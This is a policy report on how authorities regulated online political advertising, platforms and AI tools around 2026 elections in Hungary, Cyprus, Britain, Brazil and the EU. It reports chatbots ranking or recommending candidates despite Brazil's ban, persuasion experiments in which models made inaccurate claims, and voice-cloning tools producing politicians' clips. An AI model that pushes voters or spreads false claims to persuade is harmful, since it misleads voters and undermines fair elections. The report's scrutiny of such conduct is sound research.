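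Hungary could not have sent the notification. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) reports that a Hungarian media organisation asked the justice ministry in January which authority would enforce the regulation and what penalties it could impose. The ministry replied that it held no data on the matter. Liberties concluded that, less than three months before the vote and four years after the vaccination data episode, Hungary had appointed no authority and set no penalties.

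### Meta and Google stop selling political advertisements

The largest sellers of political advertising in the EU left the market before the regulation applied. *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024) announced Google's decision on 14 November 2024, and the company completed its withdrawal on 22 September 2025. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) gave 6 October 2025 as the date Meta would withdraw. TikTok had banned political advertising worldwide in 2019. Candidates can still post unpaid content on these platforms.

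Google objected that the regulation's definition of political advertising was too broad for it to identify such advertisements reliably at scale. Meta complained mostly about complexity, legal uncertainty and the limits on targeting, which it said would make advertisements less relevant to users. But a platform that bans political advertisements also has to recognise them. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) uses the regulation's definition, so Google must apply the criteria it objected to in order to enforce its ban.

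According to *The Houdini Ads* (2025), a study by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, the Hungarian government and its allies paid for 87% of the €10.6 million spent on Google and Meta advertisements in the country in the first nine months of 2025. Most political advertisements disappeared after Google and Meta banned them, which took away a large paid advantage from the governing side. The rest became harder to trace because Google closed its archive of past political advertisements, and advertisements that Meta does not recognise as political carry no information about spending or targeting.

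In Hungary, the fact-checking site Lakmusz reported that 14 of the 106 Fidesz constituency candidates were still running political advertisements on Facebook in January 2026. Liberties found that three new pages posing as lifestyle or regional news outlets ran 1,257 advertisements featuring the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, and that Meta classified 45 of them as political.

Anonymous operators then concentrated on Tuzson's constituency, which has about 76,000 voters. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár et al., 2026) traced 662 advertisements to four Facebook pages, which all promoted AI-generated videos to the same five municipalities. Two pages showed soldiers dying in a war, a theme of the governing party's campaign. The other two praised candidates of small opposition parties and attacked the candidate of Tisza, the main challenger. Both small parties denied any connection. Nobody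 has identified the operators, and Tisza's candidate won the seat.

Meta removed many of these advertisements without stopping the campaigns. On the page with the most advertisements, it took down one of the 70 launched in January, 175 of the 233 launched in February and 65 of the 76 launched in March. Another page ran at least one advertisement every day from 20 February to 10 April, because its operators usually posted the same video again within a day. Meta removed one war video from the first page by 28 February. That day the video reappeared on a page created the day before, where it ran for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 accounts, some of which may have belonged to people who could not vote there. The operators targeted people only by location, so a campaign in a small constituency can reach most of the people it wants without psychological profiles.

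Researchers in Cyprus searched the platforms' advertising archives for the names of the parties and all 753 candidates in the parliamentary election of May 2026. The results, which Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, reported, differ considerably from Hungary's:

| Platform | Hungary, April 2026 | Cyprus, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Removed 73% of the 1,739 items that Political Capital reported | Carried at least 2,457 political advertisements and removed under 1% while they were running |
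| Google | Removed none of 15 reported advertisements | Carried 15 political advertisements, all from one advertiser |
| TikTok | Found no violation in a reported network of 105 accounts | Carried 887 political advertisements from 67 advertisers |

Meta's Hungarian figure measures how often it acted on items that experts flagged, while the Cypriot figure measures how often it acted on all the items the researchers later found. In the 30 hours after the researchers met the company, 687 removal notices appeared. Outsiders did the detection, which in Cyprus took two people about a month each.

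The Cypriot researchers attribute Google's result to its checks on advertisers' identities. Meta asked advertisers whether an advertisement was political but did not check whether they were candidates, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Google's checks did not help in Hungary, where the 15 advertisements promoted a government petition and the company never replied to the complaint. Identity checks can keep out candidates, whose names are on a public list, but a platform still has to decide when a government's information campaign is political, and it may be reluctant to tell a government that its campaign is political.

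Campaigns can also pay influencers directly, without using the platform's advertising system. Liberties argues that these posts will escape the EU archive because influencers are small businesses. The article on the archive contains no such exemption, but Bressanelli and Bernardi describe influencers' duties as uncertain. Either way, a post will not appear in the archive if the influencer doesn't declare the payment.

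### The British imprint

Britain requires much less of advertisers. Since November 2023, under the Elections Act 2022, digital campaign material has had to carry an imprint giving the name and address of its promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter published it. The duty applies all year round to paid political advertisements from anyone, and to unpaid material from parties, candidates and some other campaigners. The Electoral Commission enforces it against parties and campaign groups with fines of up to £20,000, and the police deal with material about particular candidates.

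An imprint does not show what the advertisement cost, who received it or why, and no public archive collects the material. The Information Commissioner is responsible for consent and profiling. The imprint rule is useful to an election authority because anyone can see a breach in a screenshot. The four Hungarian pages would have broken the British rule with their first advertisement, but the Electoral Commission could not have fined their operators without finding them.

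Britain's voters may currently have more information about political advertising on Facebook than voters in the EU, even though British law is weaker. Meta's withdrawal applies only to the EU, and elsewhere it still requires political advertisers to prove their identity and publishes their spending and some information about targeting. But these practices are company policy, and Meta could end them as it did in the EU. An authority that relies on a platform's archive should save copies during the campaign.

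### Do tailored messages persuade more?

Limits on targeting protect privacy, but they also rest on a fear that a message written for one person will persuade them better than any general argument. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review, found three studies that compared targeted and untargeted messages from language models, none of which showed a significant difference.

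*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test since then. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models which side to argue and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

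For the test of personalisation, some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons. Others learned from, or chose their replies with the help of, data that also included age, gender, ideology and party. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the gain from personalisation with other changes:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using data about the participant | 0.43 |
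| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Personalisation had a real effect, but it did not exceed one point under any method. Arguing with facts added about five times as much, and models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive.

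Across all conversations, only 81% of those claims were accurate, and when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors did not appear to cause the persuasion, since a model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more convincing.

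Other experiments have produced partly similar results. In a May 2025 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponents, the odds that they moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without the details, it had no significant advantage. The study suggests that personal data can matter more than Hackenburg and colleagues found, but it was far smaller than theirs and its estimate has a wide margin of error.

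Hause Lin and colleagues tested how conversations with AI models about real candidates affect voters, and published the results in Nature in December 2025. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), opposition voters shifted by around 10 points. Models that could not use facts were much less persuasive.

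These experiments tested only part of microtargeting. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the issue, while a real campaign can use personal data to decide which issue to raise and whom not to contact. Any chatbot adapts to what a person says, so even the "untailored" conversations were partly tailored. Participants were paid, and most voters will not spend nine minutes talking to a party's chatbot. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may make better use of personal data.

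### Targeting, volume or accuracy

If the aim is to limit how far AI can sway voters, the evidence supports rules on accuracy more than rules on targeting. The EU's consent rules would remove the 0.43 points and leave the larger effects unchanged. They are easier to defend on other grounds, because they stop a government from reusing vaccination data, and the notices make it harder for a candidate to promise different things to different groups without anyone finding out.

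Spending caps have long limited the volume of campaigning. They work when reaching each additional voter costs money, but AI has weakened the link between spending and reach. A party could use AI to hold 100,000 conversations with voters for less than the price of a television campaign. A cap on the number of messages would be hard to check and would restrict honest campaigning.

Rules on accuracy would require an authority to judge whether campaigns' claims are true, a role the heads of the British and Australian commissions do not want. A narrower duty may work for campaign chatbots. The campaign would keep its chatbot's transcripts, and the authority would check a random sample for false claims about voting procedures and candidates' records. In the British experiments, an AI checker's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That agreement is close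 enough to identify a chatbot that often makes false claims, but not to justify fining a party over a single sentence.

Such a duty would also address a weakness in the EU regulation. When a voter tells a party's chatbot that she worries about her rent, she supplies the data herself, and it is unclear whether the reply counts as a targeted advertisement. The consent rules were written for advertisements that platforms show to people, but in the experiments AI was most persuasive in conversation.

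## How authorities work with platforms

Private companies hold most of the information an election authority needs about an online campaign. The authority can ask for their help through a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that usually carries no penalties, or it can rely on a law that obliges them to act. Brazil's electoral court uses both. In the European Union the main law is the Digital Services Act of 2022, which gives election authorities no powers of their own.

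### Brazil's agreements for 2026

On 16 July 2026, eleven weeks before the first round of voting, the TSE met Google, X, LinkedIn, Meta, Telegram, TikTok and Kwai, a short-video platform. The TSE's president, Nunes Marques, called for a joint effort and a clear division of responsibilities, according to the court's *Eleições 2026* (2026). A week later he signed memoranda with X, Google and LinkedIn, all of which expire on 31 December.

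Under its memorandum with X, the TSE sends its reports to a dedicated e-mail address (TSE, 2026). Its memoranda with Google (TSE, 2026) and LinkedIn (TSE, 2026) use SIADE, the court's own system for passing on alerts about election disinformation.

| Promise | X | Google | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Receive and process reports within 24 hours | None | None |
| Standard for acting on a report | X's own rules | Google's own policies | LinkedIn's own policies |
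| Official information | Best efforts to show prompts that link to the court | Links to the court, election apps in its store, a page on search trends | News chosen by its editors |
| Training for court staff | Yes | Yes | Yes, or written material instead |
| Reports on results | None | None | Its half-yearly transparency report, in Portuguese |
| Deceptive AI | Exchange information in good faith | Exchange information in good faith | Nothing |
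| Penalty for failure | Expressly excluded | None | None |

LinkedIn's text describes the procedure in the most detail. The court screens each complaint against a public collection of its own past decisions, then forwards the likely cases with their exact web addresses. LinkedIn decides what to do under its policies.

No company promised to remove a post simply because the court had reported it. X's 24-hour deadline covers only receiving and processing a report, so X could meet it and still leave the post up. X also did not agree to keep data about reported accounts for longer than the law requires. If investigators want older records months after the vote, the court must have made a separate legal request in time. None of the three companies agreed to label synthetic media or supply data on how far a post had spread.

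Only the memorandum with X explicitly exempts the company from liability or sanctions if it cannot meet a commitment. The other two set no penalties. Either side can leave any of the agreements at any time by written notice, so a company could lawfully withdraw just before the vote. The main consequence for the company would be embarrassment, since the court publishes the full texts.

### The record since 2020

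In *Integridade da informação nas eleições e plataformas digitais*, Pontalti, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) at IDP compared the court's agreements for the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections and found that the terms became more specific over time. In 2020 some companies offered the court a way to report content. By 2022 every agreement the researchers examined included one, but no company committed to removing what the court reported.

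Meta said it acted on 85% of 530 reports in 2022, and TikTok said it removed 106 of the 128 links it received that year. Both rates are far higher than those for electoral disinformation that Irish researchers reported in 2025. The court screens its reports and can fall back on legal powers, which may explain much of the difference. Twitter (now X) and Google gave no comparable figures.

Those two results also cover very little of the court's work. Between June 2022 and March 2023, SIADE received 43,559 alerts, and the court forwarded 26,285 to platforms. (The court reports that share as 68%, but its own totals give 60%.) Meta and TikTok together accounted for 658 reports. Even if all of those came through SIADE, the public knows the outcome of only 2.5% of the alerts the court forwarded.

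For 2024 the court set up a centre to coordinate with the platforms in real time. Meta agreed to review the court's reports and act within 24 hours, or tell the court if it could not. TikTok and X agreed to try to finish their reviews in that time. Pontalti and colleagues point out that the court published no figures on reports per platform, response rates or measures taken, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies met the deadline.

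Independent checks during the 2022 campaign were less flattering than the companies' figures. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* brings together three of them:

- NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that Meta had approved at least 21 Facebook advertisements containing electoral disinformation between 26 June and 31 July.
- Global Witness, a campaign group, submitted ten test advertisements with false claims about the election. Meta approved all ten.
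- Researchers in Bahia and at a national institute for digital democracy found gaps in how Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube checked content and handled complaints.

The 21 advertisements are a minimum, and there is no total to compare them with. Meta reported rejecting 135,000 political advertisements for that election, but that figure does not show how many it approved that it should have rejected. The Global Witness test is small but gives stronger evidence, because if Meta had been stopping even a quarter of such advertisements, the chance of ten approvals in a row would have been only about 6%.

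The Resource Centre's conclusion that the companies were breaking their agreements with the court is doubtful as a reading of Meta's agreement. The commitments that Pontalti and colleagues list for Meta in 2022 include a reporting channel, election labels and access to its advertising archive, but not screening advertisements before publication. Meta could approve all ten test advertisements without breaking these commitments. The reporting channel deals only with content that the court has already found.

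### Agreements backed by duties

Brazil's court also has binding rules. Since 2024, Article 9-D of its campaign resolution has required platforms to adapt their terms of use, run effective reporting channels, take corrective and preventive measures, and publish the results. Pontalti and colleagues see this as the basis for co-regulation, in which the court sets goals and limits and platforms choose the technical means under public supervision. They regard the memoranda as an early, incomplete form of co-regulation.

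The law adds penalties and also binds companies that have not signed a memorandum. A memorandum could not have given the court grounds for its 17 orders to Meta in October 2026 or the fine that followed. X's exemption from penalties covers only the promises in its memorandum, so the company must still obey court orders and the resolution.

The agreements specify practical details that a general rule lacks: whom to contact, what a report must contain, and who trains the judges' staff. They also let the court quickly report posts that break a platform's rules but may not break the law. A court official can report a post with only its web address, while a judge needs a case and a legal ground to order its removal.

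Article 9-D needs that kind of detail. Calabrese and Müller (2025), in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy Around the World*, relay the criticism that the resolution demands preventive action without saying how to measure it. An agreement could set a standard, such as reviewing every court report within 24 hours and counting the outcomes each week. A platform that missed the standard would then have to explain to a judge how it had met its legal duty in some other way. The 2026 memoranda are not linked to the resolution in this way.

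Agreed targets would fit naturally in the compliance plans that the court has required since March 2026. Pontalti and colleagues also recommend a standard format for public reports and yearly independent audits for the largest platforms. With a standard format, the missing Twitter and Google figures would have been obvious at once in 2022.

Stricter requirements can also drive a company out of part of the market. In 2022 Google promised the court a transparency report on political advertising in Brazil. In 2024 the court required platforms that sell such advertising to keep a public archive of it, and Google stopped selling it in Brazil that May. The 2026 agreement with Google does not mention political advertising.

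### The Digital Services Act and elections

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check their compliance every year. The European Commission can fine companies that break the rules up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

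In April 2024, the Commission adopted guidelines that list steps for platforms to take for an election, which the Act itself does not do. They advise platforms to prepare for each election separately, label political advertising and AI-generated content, work with national authorities and fact-checkers, and set up an incident response team. The guidelines are not binding, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a platform that does not follow them must show the Commission that its own measures work equally well.

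The EU's Digital Services Act gives co-regulation a stronger legal foundation than Brazil's memoranda do. Companies must address risks to elections but may choose their methods. The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation works similarly. Companies sign it voluntarily, and since July 2025 it has been a benchmark for judging whether signatories meet their duties under the Act. X left the code but remains subject to the Act.

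On 10 November 2026 the Commission published a draft revision, prompted by advances in generative AI and more sophisticated manipulation. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* lists five main changes:

- **Foreign manipulation:** platforms should detect coordinated accounts early and dismantle the networks behind them.
- **Recommender systems:** platforms should test their algorithms for manipulation before every national election, and log changes to them during the six months before the vote.
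- **AI-generated content:** deepfakes should carry a clear label that stays attached when people share them, and platforms should quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates.
- **Candidates:** platforms should offer every candidate a dedicated channel and deal swiftly with threats, harassment and impersonation.
- **Reporting:** within 30 days of an election, platforms should report on their measures to the Commission and national authorities, and publish a version for the public.

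The six-month log would provide the record of changes that Brazil's court lacked in its case against Meta, and the public report would fill the gap in the Brazilian figures. The demand for fast removal is weaker than it looks because it applies only to deepfakes that are illegal under national law. A deepfake of a candidate might have to come down in one member state but be lawful in another.

The consultation lasted two weeks. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, expects the Commission to adopt the final text before the end of the year.

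### Who does what in the EU

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator for the Act. Several bodies therefore share the work in any one election:

| Body | Its part in an election | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Enforces the duty to reduce election risks on the largest platforms | Run or judge a national election |
| Digital Services Coordinator | Supervises smaller platforms; brings platforms, authorities and researchers together before the vote | Enforce the election-risk duty on the largest platforms |
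| Election authority | Supplies official information, reports false content, applies national election law | Enforce the Act |

The election authority is usually the first to know that a claim about voting is false, as Ireland's was with the Connolly video, but the European Commission is the body that can punish a platform for weak safeguards.

Germany's February 2025 election is an example of this arrangement in a large country. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research group, describes the Commission's role there as indirect, relying on investigations already under way, non-binding guidance, and tools such as the code's Rapid Response System, through which approved organisations flag urgent content. On 31 January, three weeks before the vote, the German coordinator held a stress test in which platforms and public authorities worked through invented scenarios. Such an exercise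 can test contacts and procedures, but not what a ranking algorithm does with millions of real posts.

Many of these regulators, including the Commission, have too few staff, according to Calabrese and Müller. Some countries were also slow to set up the system. In May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to properly appoint a coordinator or give it the necessary powers.

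### The TikTok investigation

The Act's first big election test followed Romania's annulled presidential vote. On 5 December 2024, eleven days after the first round, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on election risks. Twelve days later it opened a formal investigation into whether TikTok had done enough to limit those risks, looking at its recommender system and its handling of political advertising. The power to order preservation is an advantage of having a law, since X's agreement with Brazil's court includes nothing similar.

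The investigation has produced no decision. On 8 October 2026 the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence and information, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Romania had long since held its new election, and a finding two years later does not help the voters concerned. Brazil's court, by contrast, gave Meta its orders within two weeks of the first round. The Commission faces a harder question, because it must establish whether a whole system of safeguards was adequate. Brazil's judges have also left their own hardest question open.

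In December 2025, after a two-year case, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The reasons included flaws in X's advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. Election monitors depend on both ad archives and public data.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission also issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed, saying that it draws users into harmful streams of videos about sadness and self-harm. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that EU officials called it their first direct challenge to a recommender system built on engagement. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the investigators concluded that it had not analysed them properly. The case does not concern elections, and TikTok can still contest it. If the finding stands,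 the Commission could apply the same reasoning to a feed that promotes one candidate, and it would have a precedent for rejecting a company's own risk assessment.

A faster procedure for emergencies is still being prepared. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commission was working on a protocol for major incidents. National regulators were still discussing it a year later.

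### International IDEA's lessons from 2024

Calabrese and Müller wrote their study for International IDEA and the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of democracy organisations. They draw five lessons from the elections of 2024 for the EU:

- **Make the rules fit together.** In the United States, a patchwork of state laws and company policies lets people who spread disinformation pick the least regulated channel.
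- **Close the gaps on AI.** The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if someone intends it to influence elections, but developers build few tools for that stated purpose.
- **Do not rely on voluntary rules alone.** They need clear standards and a means of enforcement.
- **Watch new channels.** Campaigns increasingly use encrypted messages and paid influencers.
- **Deal with causes outside the internet.** Rules for platforms cannot repair public distrust or polarisation.

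The third lesson has the strongest support, which comes from Brazil, where companies could approve false advertisements or withhold figures without breaking any promise. The others are sensible judgments based on selected cases. Calabrese and Müller say their examples are illustrative and draw heavily on the United States, Brazil and India.

Their account of the EU's own record is more open to question, because it may give the Digital Services Act too much credit. They describe the European Parliament elections of June 2024 as mostly under control, partly because the Act made platforms take extra measures. But they also report that the feared flood of AI misinformation did not appear in Britain's general election a month later, although the Act does not apply there.

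### What the companies still control

Under either an agreement or a law, an authority depends on data, staff and access that the platform controls. A law can compel a company to hand over records, but the authority has to know which records to ask for and have people who can read them. In 2026, Meta gave Brazil's court incomplete answers even though the court's orders were binding. The same problem affects advertising in the EU. A European Commission study, *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), concludes that the Digital Services Act has so far failed to make it clearer whether large platforms' safeguards for advertising work.

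Monitors can lose access to platform data between elections or even during one. CrowdTangle was a Meta tool that let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading fastest. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case against Meta, partly because the company planned to close CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement. Within weeks, Meta responded by adding the public dashboards monitors needed for each EU country, in time for the June elections. It shut down CrowdTangle and the dashboards in August, so monitors had the dashboards for only one election.

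An agreement that depends on a named contact is of little use once the company has no staff in the country, and staff can leave quickly. X signed a memorandum with Brazil's electoral court for the 2024 municipal elections, then closed its Brazilian office that August in a dispute with the Supreme Court over orders to block accounts. The Supreme Court suspended the platform at the end of the month after X failed to name a legal representative. X was still offline in Brazil on the day of the first round.

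X returned and signed again in 2026, on looser terms. Under the 2024 agreement, reports went through SIADE, and X had to tell the court if it could not finish a review within 24 hours. Under the new one, reports go to an e-mail address, and X no longer has to tell the court about delays. The court therefore has to keep its own careful log of reports to be able to show later how long X took to answer.

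Laws can also change. On 4 December 2026 the Commission invited comments on how well the Digital Services Act and its codes of conduct are working, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). Calabrese and Müller report that some European parties and American technology companies are pressing to weaken the Act. But amending it would take a public vote in the European Parliament and the approval of national governments, whereas X could end its agreement with Brazil's court by sending a letter.

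An authority can find out how dependent it is on platforms several months before a campaign starts. It can send each platform test reports and time the replies, request a sample of the data it would need in a dispute, and check that its staff can open and understand the files. If a company answers late or sends unusable data in March, the authority still has time to change its rules, hire an expert or go to court before an October vote.

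## How authorities work with AI developers

AI developers, the companies that build or offer tools for generating text, voices, images or video, can act before a fake reaches a platform. They can refuse to clone a voice or write campaign messages, mark a picture as synthetic, or change what a chatbot tells voters. Authorities that monitor public posts will not see a chatbot's answers, because only the user sees them.

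Developers control only the tools they run themselves. Some publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can run a copy on their own computer and remove its safeguards. Small firms also sell voice cloning with few checks. Rules for developers therefore mainly constrain people who use well-known services for convenience, including many campaigns and supporters. For example, Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that the cloned Biden voice in the New Hampshire robocalls came from ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices, and that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible, though thousands of voters had already heard the calls.

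### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, less than a month after those calls, twenty technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference against deceptive AI in that year's elections. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and ElevenLabs were among them, and others joined later. Its eight commitments included assessing their own models, developing ways to mark synthetic content, trying to detect deceptive fakes of candidates and officials, and being open about their policies. The accord had no penalties, and no outside body checked whether the companies kept to it.

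Several outsiders tried to check anyway. Mark Warner, a US senator, wrote to the signatories in May 2024 and published their replies in August. He was disappointed that few of them gave people a clear way to report an impersonation. That spring, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six voice-cloning tools with the voices of eight politicians and got a convincing clip in 193 of 240 attempts. ElevenLabs blocked the voices of the American and British politicians but not the other European ones. A year after the signing, the Brennan Center reviewed the accord and found that outsiders had no reliable way to tell how far the companies had kept their promises.

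AI companies' own figures are not enough to judge how well their safeguards work. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the main American candidates in the month before the November 2024 election, but that figure doesn't show how many requests got past the filter.

### ElevenLabs and the list of forbidden voices

Brazil's electoral court (TSE) has gone further than a general pledge by bringing AI companies into its programme against disinformation. In March 2026 the election lawyer Fernando Neisser told Courthouse News that the court had no working relationship with OpenAI and probably wouldn't have one in time for the October election. But on 16 July OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs became the first AI companies to join the programme, according to TeleSíntese's *TSE inclui OpenAI, Anthropic e ElevenLabs em programa de combate à desinformação* (2026).

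In August the court made a separate agreement with ElevenLabs that provides for a list of "forbidden voices", which the TSE described as those of candidates and election officials. According to Correio do Povo's *TSE firma acordo com empresa de IA para impedir clonagem de voz*, Brazil's electoral courts will be able to block digital copies of sensitive profiles.

Systems that block the cloning of listed voices usually turn a recording into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that describes how a person sounds. When a customer uploads a sample to clone, the software compares its voiceprint with every one on the list and refuses the request if any is close enough. The operator decides how close a match must be. Requiring a closer match reduces the number of people refused merely because they sound like a candidate, but it also makes the software more likely to miss listed voices in noisy or distorted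 recordings.

A longer list also leads to more wrongful refusals. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a list of 100 voices would cause it to wrongly refuse about one customer in 10,000. More than 28,000 people stood in Brazil's 2022 general election, and listing them all would raise that to about one in 36. At that rate, ElevenLabs would soon be under pressure to loosen the check. A list of presidential candidates and senior judges is easy to run, but a full list would most help candidates for state assemblies, who have the least press coverage to correct a fake.

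Even a perfect match protects only the people listed. Jair Bolsonaro could not stand in 2026 and held no election office, so a list of candidates and officials would have left out his voice, which his son's party used at its convention. In Ireland, the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly imitated a newsreader and a political correspondent as well as the candidate. Some of the most popular synthetic content in the Brazilian campaign copied no real person. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that AI-made "voters" declaring whom they would support had drawn 7.4 million views on TikTok by late August.

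A blocked customer can also go to another service or download an open model. The agreement is still worth having because it costs little and can stop a clip from being made, whereas a removal order applies only once the clip exists. Court staff could easily check compliance by submitting recordings of listed candidates, some clean and some from noisy rallies, and counting the refusals.

The same list would need an exception in India, where the Election Commission's advisory lets leaders consent to clones of their own voices. Brazil's deepfake ban applies even when the person consents, so a block without exceptions fits Brazilian law, though it also stops a candidate from having her speech dubbed into an Indigenous language.

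### Brazil's ban on voting advice

The court did not ask chatbot companies for their agreement. In March 2026 it added a paragraph to its campaign resolution that binds every provider of an AI system, and it applies even when the user asks for the forbidden answer. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, reproduce the text. Providers may not:

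- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns or parties;
- give opinions, state a preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly;
- create sexual or nude images of candidates, or alter images to that effect.

Boselli and colleagues, who work for Brazilian digital rights groups, support the rule. They argue that chatbots give people private, personalised answers without public scrutiny, which makes errors and unequal treatment even harder to identify. In a 2025 survey they cite, 9.7% of Brazilians, and 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34, said they used chatbots as a source of information.

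Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of invented voters and asked which party suited each voter best. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first, often for voters whose views fitted another party better. This kind of bias matters even if the companies did not intend it.

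The argument against banning chatbots from giving voting advice is that voters ask for it. Voting-advice websites in the Netherlands and Germany have matched people's policy views with party positions for decades, which helps people who won't read every party's manifesto. But these sites publish their questions and the positions they compare, so a party can complain about its score. A chatbot can't offer that, and its answer may change when the company updates the model. A rule that allowed advice from a published and tested method would still help these voters, though a court would have to judge the method.

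The wording is also very broad. A chatbot that answers "who is running for president?" has to list the candidates in some order, and the first one has arguably been "prioritised". A poll summary ranks candidates by definition.

João Victor Archegas, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), said in Courthouse News that companies would find it hard to make different versions of one model just for an election period, so complying could require structural changes to their systems. He also thought it would be very difficult to make foreign companies follow Brazilian rules.

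The technical part of this objection is weaker than it sounds. Retraining a model for one country would be expensive, but a company can instead put a filter in front of the model or give it extra instructions for users in Brazil. Meta AI did something like this in March 2026, when it blocked all election questions. Filters are crude, though. Meta AI's uneven refusals during the October campaign probably came from a block Meta added to comply with Brazil's election rules.

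### Whether the chatbots complied

The best evidence comes from ITS Rio itself. It tested seven chatbots in March, before the rule applied, and again in May. For each round it opened a new free account with every service and asked 12 questions, each in a fresh conversation. They included "who should I vote for?", who would make the best governor in each of five states, and who would be best on crime, health and the economy. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates:

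| Service | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The average rose after the ban, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. Meta had moved to a new family of models in April, and the election block disappeared. Across the other six services, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. That change is too small to attribute to the ban, because most of the percentages appear to be based on only eleven answers per service, so a single answer moves a service's result by nine points. Chatbots can also answer the same question differently on another day.

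ITS Rio also used a strict standard. Because the courts had not yet settled what the rule means, it counted any ranking, whatever the criteria. For example, Claude declined to name a best candidate but then summarised polls in which Lula led, while Perplexity gave the odds on Polymarket, a foreign betting site. A judge might well excuse Claude's answer but not Perplexity's. The figures therefore measure how often chatbots ranked candidates, not how often they told Brazilians whom to vote for.

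Later tests suggest that open recommendations became less common but did not disappear. In April, chatbots were still answering "who is the best candidate?", according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). In August, the campaign group Eko found chatbots that got election facts wrong and suggested candidates, and a newspaper's own test found differences between services, according to *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026). Two days before the first round, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reported a study by the Brazilian university FGV in which the chatbots did not recommend anyone. But when an answer named both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, it named Lula first 98.7% of the time.

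That figure need not mean political bias, because Lula was the sitting president and many sources name the incumbent first. Being named first still gives a candidate a small, constant advantage, and alphabetical order would give it to Flávio. Shuffling the names in each answer would remove the advantage, and the court could specify this in its next revision.

Brazil's federal prosecution service (MPF), as well as the court, can act on these results. In its cooperation agreement with ITS Rio, the MPF (2026) agreed to analyse the institute's chatbot reports and contact any AI provider that had broken the rule. This lets outside researchers report directly to a body with legal powers, which researchers in Ireland could not do when they reported posts to platforms.

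### OpenAI's plan and the developers' own policies

The court also required providers to explain in advance how they would comply. OpenAI submitted its answer on 16 August 2026, the day official campaigning began. Its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) mainly covers ChatGPT, and the company wrote that it meets the ban on voting advice through several layers of general safeguards rather than a single election filter. It trains its models to stay objective on politics and not to manipulate anyone's views. Automated tools then look for prohibited requests, and staff review serious cases.

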